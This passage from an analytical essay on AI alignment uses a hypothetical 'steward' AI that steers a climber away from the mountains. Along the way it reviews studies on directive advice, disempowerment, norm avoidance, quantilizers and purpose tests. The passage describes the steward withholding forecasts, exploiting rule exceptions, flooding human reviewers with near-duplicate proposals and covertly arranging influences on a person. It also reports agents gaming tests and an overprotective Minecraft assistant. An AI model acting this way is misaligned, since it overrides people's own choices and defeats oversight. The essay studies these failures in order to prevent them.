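*Remembered as Brief* (2026) presented assistants with 20 choices that depend on a person's values. It counted an answer as directive if two language-model judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's stored memory of the user was neutral, between 0% and 3% of answers were directive. Directive answers were more common when the memory suggested that the user liked brevity, and most common when the researchers had planted a preference in the memory.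 The user would see only the recommendation, not the stored belief behind it. An assistant that leaves out the trade-off to keep an answer short does what the user asked, but it also makes part of the user's decision.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found low to moderate support among current assistants for six behaviours that help people keep control over their lives, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a good average can hide the kind of failure R5 was meant to prevent. Language models simulated the users' questions and graded the answers.

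The largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?*, suggests that some people ask for the influence. Its researchers, some of them Anthropic staff, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Since transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

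Typically, a user asks whether a partner is manipulative, or what to write to an ex, and the assistant gives a verdict or a finished message. Some users sent the message and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Few pushed back during the conversation. R2 protects Ana's refusals, so it would not apply to these cases.

Users also gave more thumbs-up to conversations with this potential than to others, but they rated conversations in which they had visibly acted against their own values well below average. The researchers then tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers in training, and it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. Training on ratings might therefore leave the problem unchanged or make it worse, depending on how closely the training follows what users reward in the moment.

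The study covers one company's product and uses a language model to classify each conversation in isolation. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill, on the grounds that someone who switches from navigating by the stars to using GPS is no less able to live by their values. By that standard, the Ana who has forgotten how to read a map might not be disempowered, as long as she understands her situation and still gets where she wants to go.

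Some developers' guidance addresses overruling people's choices. Under a specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice on matters that are "legitimately theirs to decide". This sets a priority, like the instruction that stopped the cheating on programming tasks, and it would keep an assistant from lecturing Ana or withholding a route map. But neither the order in which a crew repairs paths nor a shop's lease is Ana's to decide, so the steward could follow the specification and still keep both of its near-misses.

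Some evidence also suggests that today's models don't protect people the way the steward does. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), nine models put a person or animal at low risk ahead of an object facing greater immediate damage. Sometimes a model correctly identified which was in more danger and chose the person or animal anyway. That choice may well be right, and none of these cases involved overriding anybody's wishes. Still, the behavior looks more like following a rule about whom to protect than adding up expected losses, and an agent that works this way has less reason to look for substitutes when someone forbids an action.

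### How far a clear instruction reaches

Clear instructions helped most when the model just read them and then did a task. By following the instruction, Ozer and Nti's agents gave up only a passing test, which the instruction had already told them they didn't need. Even in this kind of setting, many of Okamoto and colleagues' models stopped following the instruction when there was a weak fine or an urgent deadline.

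Models shifted from blocked behaviour to unblocked alternatives most clearly during training, which kept rewarding whatever still worked. Williams and colleagues saw this with their filter, and Liu and colleagues with their simulated regulations. These experiments used different models and tasks, so I am inferring the contrast between reading a rule and training against it. One could test this by training a model to pass Ozer and Nti's programming tests, with their short instruction in place throughout, to see whether the cheating returned.

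The steward is more like the trained models than the ones that only read an instruction, because its objective still rewards every day that Ana spends off the mountain. But even without the clarifying instruction, the two Claude models reported the conflict honestly in 238 of 240 episodes. Training had evidently given them a habit of favouring the specification, at least in tasks like these, so a capable model need not exploit every priority left unstated.

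These results don't show whether such a habit would survive in something like the steward. Greater ability went with more loophole use among some of Choi and colleagues' models and with none among the Claude models that Ozer and Nti tested. None of the experiments involved a system with a kind objective that was far more capable than the people it affected. The researchers could also check for loophole use, because they knew which test was wrong and could find Gemini's extra line in its program. Ana's makers would have no such check, since they would see only that a stream had washed away a path and that a crew had not reached it yet.

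## Remedies and what each one leaves open

When the steward flies Ana off the north face against her will, everyone can see that R2 has lapsed. This makes the near-miss easier to investigate than a lost path, because the makers can at least ask why the rule stopped applying.

### Who brought about the exception

Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because people wanted a way around the restrictions on going out. Someone who adopted a dog for that reason broke no rule but defeated the rule's purpose, while people who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. Researchers who train agents to follow rules have tried to turn this difference into a test.

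One example is a vegan version of Pac-Man. The player may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so a player that maximizes its score has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

In this research, a rule is defeated when an exception to it applies. An agent that then acts against the rule is guilty of norm avoidance unless it has one of two excuses:

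- Something other than the agent made the exception apply, and the agent could not reach its goal while keeping to the rule.
- The exception came to apply while the agent was pursuing another goal by fully compliant means, and every compliant way to that goal would have triggered it.

An agent is responsible for an exception if some other action open to it would have made the exception less likely to apply. The agent keeps a record of the exceptions it is responsible for, so it can't trigger one now and later use it as if it had played no part.

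The researchers based three methods on this test. Each ranks the agent's aims, and a lower aim counts only when the options tie on every higher one.

- Lex breaks as few rules as possible, then avoids acting against rules whose exceptions it brought about, then maximizes reward.
- Lex-C adds two aims just before reward. It reaches as many of its goals as it can, and then keeps to a defeated rule where possible, even if it did not cause the exception.
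- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives the agent for using an exception that arose on its best compliant route to another goal.

They compared these with an agent that only maximizes reward, in six tiny worlds where they had decided in advance which behaviour was correct.

| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route, so a car may use the pavement | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
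| The same, but a longer route exists | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| An energy buyer takes too little from a shared pool so that it may buy from the national grid | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The same, but it took less in order to share with neighbours | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| A tram waits for more passengers so that it is late and may speed | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
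| The same at a very busy stop, where waiting also serves a second goal | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The fourth case is debatable. The researchers think the energy buyer may both share and buy, and they recommend Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. All six worlds are fully predictable, and the researchers supplied the signals marking when the agent had defeated a rule or reached a goal.

The test improves on the makers' earlier idea of excluding emergencies that the steward caused. The steward did not cause the storm, but it could have warned Ana, which would have made an emergency less likely, so it is responsible for the lapse and R2 still applies. The test also covers the avalanche forecast stretched over 200 slopes and the question asked at four in the morning, because the steward could have issued a narrower forecast or asked at noon.

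But the steward can benefit from the storm without overriding Ana, since the fright alone may end her winter climbing. With the earlier figures, the steward does better by keeping quiet as long as the storm has less than about a 4% chance of killing her.

Under this test, Ana may also suffer for the steward's fault. Suppose she refused any rescue before she set out, and now lies unconscious in the snow because the steward withheld the forecast. If R2 stays in force because the steward was at fault, the steward must leave her there. The makers would surely prefer that it rescue her and be penalized later for withholding the forecast, but then the steward can weigh that penalty against the gain. A steward that wants to stay blameless also has to make emergencies as unlikely as it can, and the surest way to do that is to keep Ana at home.

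Lex-O has the best results in the table, but it would probably be the easiest of the three for the steward to exploit. The steward has hundreds of respectable goals, for buses, schools and hospitals, and can look for one whose best route happens to trigger the exception it wants. The researchers acknowledge that none of the three methods covers agents that trigger exceptions for one another, so one steward could keep quiet about the storm while another flew Ana home.

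### Purpose tests in tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 2011 the barrister Graham Aaronson reviewed the problem for the UK Treasury. According to Tax Journal's *Anti-abuse rule will safeguard centre ground responsible tax planning, says Aaronson*, he found that neither specific anti-avoidance rules nor interpreting tax law according to its purpose could stop some of the most egregious schemes. Parliament then included a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013.

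The statutory text, *General anti-abuse rule*, has two steps. An arrangement first has to be a "tax arrangement", which means that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was its main purpose or one of its main purposes. It is then abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. The circumstances to consider include whether

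- the results fit the principles and policy objectives of the provisions;
- the means involve contrived or abnormal steps;
- the arrangement aims to exploit shortcomings in the provisions.

The second step is known as the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if somebody else could reasonably disagree. *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012) compares the government's draft with Aaronson's own version, which spared any arrangement that could reasonably be regarded as a reasonable exercise of the choices that tax law offers. Both versions give the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt.

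The tax authority, HMRC, has to show that an arrangement is abusive. HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* explains that the authority first asks a panel of independent tax specialists whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. HMRC considers their opinions when deciding what to do, and a court must consider them too. If HMRC goes ahead, it makes "just and reasonable" adjustments that remove the tax advantage, for example by amending a tax return. It can add a penalty of 60% of the advantage.

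A general anti-avoidance rule can make tax law less certain. Aaronson warned that a broad rule would threaten responsible tax planning and would need a system of advance clearances. Taxation's *General anti-avoidance rule steps forward* (2011) reported that he expected a narrow rule to reduce legal uncertainty. But the law firm Macfarlanes argued in *The GAAR* (2012) that the rule the government then drafted creates considerable uncertainty for normal planning, because it depends on whether a scheme is reasonable, not on whether it is artificial.

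HMRC tried to reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. According to Tax Journal's *The key difficulty is applying the GAAR*, it ran to almost 200 pages, including a 136-page part of examples. But guidance can't settle every case. The Welsh Revenue Authority, which applies a separate Welsh rule, admits that its own guidance cannot give complete certainty, because the rule is meant to catch arrangements that nobody anticipated.

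Suppose the makers give the steward a similar rule, which forbids arrangements if one of their main purposes is to get people to choose differently and nobody could reasonably regard them as consistent with the purposes of R1 to R5. The UK statute requires anyone judging an arrangement to consider any other arrangements it is part of. The steward's rule would therefore have a clear advantage over everything the makers have tried so far, because a panel could consider the whole winter in which Ana's climbing days fell from 20 to about one, instead of the bus timetable and the baker's lease separately.

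The panel would still have to establish the steward's purpose, and each of its eight measures has an ordinary justification. A person can lie about why they adopted a dog, but a machine's makers may be able to rerun its decision without the suspected reason. Suppose a first bus at nine would add 0.40 healthy years across the valley by getting passengers to the clinic earlier. A first bus at half past ten would add 0.35 in the same way and another 0.10 by keeping climbers at home, so the steward picks half past ten, for a total of 0.45. When the makers remove the gain from reduced climbing, the steward picks nine, which shows them that this gain determined its original choice.

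Rerunning the steward's decisions is a better test than reading its explanations, but the steward can get around this too. It makes thousands of decisions, and in some of them the respectable reason will be enough on its own to decide the outcome. It can also create such a reason a year ahead, for instance by moving the clinic's opening time so that passengers really do prefer the later bus. The makers would then have to rerun that earlier decision too, and perhaps the one before it.

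Penalties would need to be heavier than HMRC's. A scheme that saves £100 costs its user £60 if HMRC defeats it, leaving aside fees and interest. If HMRC defeats it with probability p, the expected gain in pounds is 100(1 − p) − 60p, which is positive whenever p is below 62.5%. Many taxpayers avoid doubtful schemes because they dislike risk or publicity, but the steward would go ahead whenever the expected gain was positive. HMRC can also recover the unpaid tax, but nobody can give Ana back the four winters or her wish to climb.

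The reasonableness test favours a persuasive defendant, because an arrangement passes if somebody could reasonably defend it, and the steward could write a good defence of almost anything. HMRC's panel works partly because taxpayers' advisers are no cleverer than the specialists who judge their schemes.

### Choosing at random among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed weakening the search instead of judging its results. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her design, the quantilizer, which starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what people would ordinarily do. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches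 zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to things people might do.

Because the quantilizer concentrates all its choices in a fraction q of the distribution, it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

P(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

The expected harm from a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times the expected harm from an ordinary action, for any kind of harm. If an ordinary action has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01. Its makers don't have to describe the harm, so they don't have to foresee it. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

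*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick will very probably be a good apple, whereas a maximizer might pick the rotten one if it scored highest. The guarantee depends on knowing roughly how many apples are rotten. The paper leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

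A quantilizing steward would be unlikely to take all eight measures against Ana in one winter. If an ordinary valley administration had an independent one-in-ten chance of adopting each measure, its chance of adopting all eight would be one in a hundred million. For a steward that quantilizes over plans for the whole winter with q = 0.1, the chance would be at most one in ten million. The steward would probably not build a second steward to do the job either, because hardly any human official would think of that.

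The result is different if the steward quantilizes each decision separately. An ordinary administration would choose the half-past-ten bus one time in ten when setting the timetable. If that option also scores highest, it fills the entire top tenth, and the steward chooses it every time. The same is true of the other seven measures, so the steward always adopts all eight. Each choice is within the limit of ten times its ordinary probability, but over eight decisions the factors multiply to a hundred million.

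Actions that are each ordinary can add up to something dangerous. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The trading program could choose its trades to spell out dangerous software, even though in any given minute an ordinary trader would make the same choice half the time.

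*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent. They are not independent in Ana's winter, because losing a convenient bus matters more once the path is gone and her friends have moved away. The makers could instead quantilize plans for Ana's whole life. That would preserve the bound but limit the steward's help to the better plans that ordinary people might have made for her.

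The base distribution is itself a problem if ordinary officials are paternalistic. Suppose 30% of what they would do about winter climbing restricts it, and these actions also score highest on healthy years. They then fill the top tenth, so the steward restricts climbing every time. The formula's limit on the probability of restriction is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 300%, so it has no effect. In general, the formula doesn't limit any kind of behaviour that ordinary people choose at least a fraction q of the time.

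Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that human demonstrations have to show whatever the designer leaves out of the objective. If the hidden loss in the demonstrations averages at most k, the loss under a quantilizer averages at most k/q. The steward would learn to respect climbers from officials who respected them, without anyone having to define respect. But it would also learn to fuss from fussy officials, and with q = 0.1 the search could make it fuss up to ten times as much.

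Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on how good or bad hidden effects can be. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when they can be very bad but not very good. If they can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* says the unlimited case fits a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. The steward's job looks worryingly similar to such a task.

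Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the explicit reward was a poor substitute for the real aim. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the real aim in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

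A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that training on human feedback usually includes something similar, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty limits the average distance but does not cap how much more likely any single action can become. Carey notes that methods that add a reward for imitation to the main reward can settle on one action with unlimited hidden loss.

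Another commenter there suggests the simpler approach of sampling N actions and taking the best. In a synthetic experiment, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) took the best of up to 65,536 samples, where each sample's score was its true value plus an error. When the errors came from a bell curve, the true value of the chosen sample kept rising as N grew. When they came from a Lévy distribution, which often produces enormous values, the true value never rose significantly above zero, because the chosen samples scored highest due to their errors. A steward whose forecasts are occasionally wrong by a huge amount would likewise pick plans because of errors in its forecasts.

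It is unclear whether a language model's human-like starting point keeps it moderate in practice. A forum commenter reported that when players of the building game Minecraft ask Anthropic's Claude to protect them, it keeps teleporting to them and builds walls around them whenever monsters are nearby. This keeps the players safe but stops them from playing. The plan resembles the steward's, though the report is only an anecdote.

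### Lists of permitted actions and people who approve new ones

The makers could instead forbid everything they have not explicitly allowed, as Yudkowsky preferred. The steward then can't do anything they failed to think of, whereas under R1 to R5 it can.

Suppose the list lets the steward forecast the weather, answer questions, lend out beacons and rescue anyone who asks. The drawback is that the list delays good new inventions. If the makers had listed only the old beacon, the valley would go without the improved one, worth 3.4 more healthy years on the earlier figures, until somebody approved it. A cure for a disease would also have to wait for approval.

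A list of permitted actions also has to describe kinds of action, and the steward can look for extreme cases of a permitted kind just as it did with prohibitions. For example, permission to answer questions also covers a 900-page answer. The makers can narrow the entries, such as by capping the length of an answer, but then they need many more entries. Approving each action separately also doesn't mean approving every combination of them. Forty permitted actions can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, about a trillion, and nobody will have checked more than a few.

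New kinds of action need human approval, and people review slowly. If reviewers can properly examine 50 proposals a day and the steward submits 500, the backlog grows by 450 a day. The makers can let it grow and do without most of the steward's ideas, or the reviewers can spend a tenth of the time on each proposal.

Hurrying is dangerous because the steward chooses what to send. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve a bad plan 2% of the time. A single bad plan will very likely be rejected. But if the steward sends a hundred versions, each different enough to look new and each with the same independent chance of approval, the probability that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ana faced the same problem with the question that came back every Monday. A limit of 50 proposals a day would protect the reviewers' time and is probably worth having. But the steward would then send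 the 50 that scored highest, and those are more likely to include an extreme plan than 50 chosen at random.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the slowness of human agreement as the central problem. It argues that an AI system should do what the people it affects would agree to under fair conditions. Because actual negotiation usually takes too much time and effort, the system should choose among less demanding substitutes, such as a simulated negotiation or a simple rule that people have already settled on. It would pick the one with the greatest expected benefit after accounting for the resources used. Actual negotiation matters most for new situations that affect several parties.

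Levine and colleagues measure the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying what each person gains from it. If Ana gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the insurer and the bus passengers gain. This protects her far better than a sum would. But a simulated negotiation needs a model of what Ana would count as a gain, and a steward that measured her gains in healthy years would credit her with three for giving up the mountain. They leave open when and how a system should go back to real people. If the steward decides this itself, it also decides which of its own plans count as new.

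### Putting autonomy into the objective

Under every remedy so far, the steward would still gain if Ana stopped climbing. The makers could change that by making her control over her own life part of the steward's objective. Closing the mountain would then count as a loss even if no rule mentioned mountains. The steward would look for ways to protect her freedom as ingeniously as it now looks for gaps in R4, and would probably repair the path before she noticed the damage. In principle, this removes the conflict, because the steward would have no reason to get around rules that serve its own aim.

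The makers would still have to say how much autonomy counts against health. The weight they tried first failed once the steward found large enough gains in healthy years. They could instead rank the two, as the methods against norm avoidance rank an agent's aims, so that no gain in health could justify any loss of autonomy. But healthy years would then matter only when two options tied exactly on autonomy, which would almost never happen. The steward might refuse to move a dangerous bus stop, even to save ten lives, because one passenger preferred the old place. Tolerating small losses of autonomy would let the steward move the bus stop, but it would then take the full allowed loss at every decision, as it did with the 2% that Turner's margin allowed.

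A definition of autonomy also has to be better as an objective than as a rule. Each of the rival definitions of freedom permitted at least one near-miss or forbade the steward altogether. A faulty definition leaves a gap in a rule, but a steward that has it as an objective will push it to its extreme. If autonomy meant the number of decisions Ana makes for herself, the steward would consult her about every bolt in the bridge. The scores of people's options have the same weakness, since a high enough weight on empowerment kept the simulated spacecraft from ever landing.

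Perhaps the steward could learn the concept from people, as language models have learned many others, without anyone writing down a definition. It could also stay unsure about borderline cases, which would give it a reason to ask Ana whether she minds a plan. Suppose the steward is 90% confident that she wouldn't mind, and the plan is worth 3 if she doesn't and −10 if she does. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7. Asking, and dropping the plan if she objects, has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so asking adds 1.0. At 99% confidence, asking adds only 0.1, and a busy steward might not bother. A more capable steward will usually be more confident, so it will ask less.

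Asking Ana first also fails where she most needs to be asked. The dinner with the sailors works only if she doesn't know who drew up the guest list, so the plan is worth nothing if the steward asks her and 1.7 on the same figures if it doesn't. The steward therefore says nothing about the dinner, though it would ask about the hut booking and the new beacon, where her answer could only help.

The makers could also forbid the steward from doing anything to a person that would stop working if it asked them first. This is one of the better rules they could write. It rules out the sailors and the well-timed invitations, because both depend on Ana's not knowing why they reached her. It does not rule out the repair queue, because the path stays broken whether or not the steward asks her. It also does little for her six-year-old niece, who will say no if the steward asks whether she minds growing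 up in a town without a climbing club.
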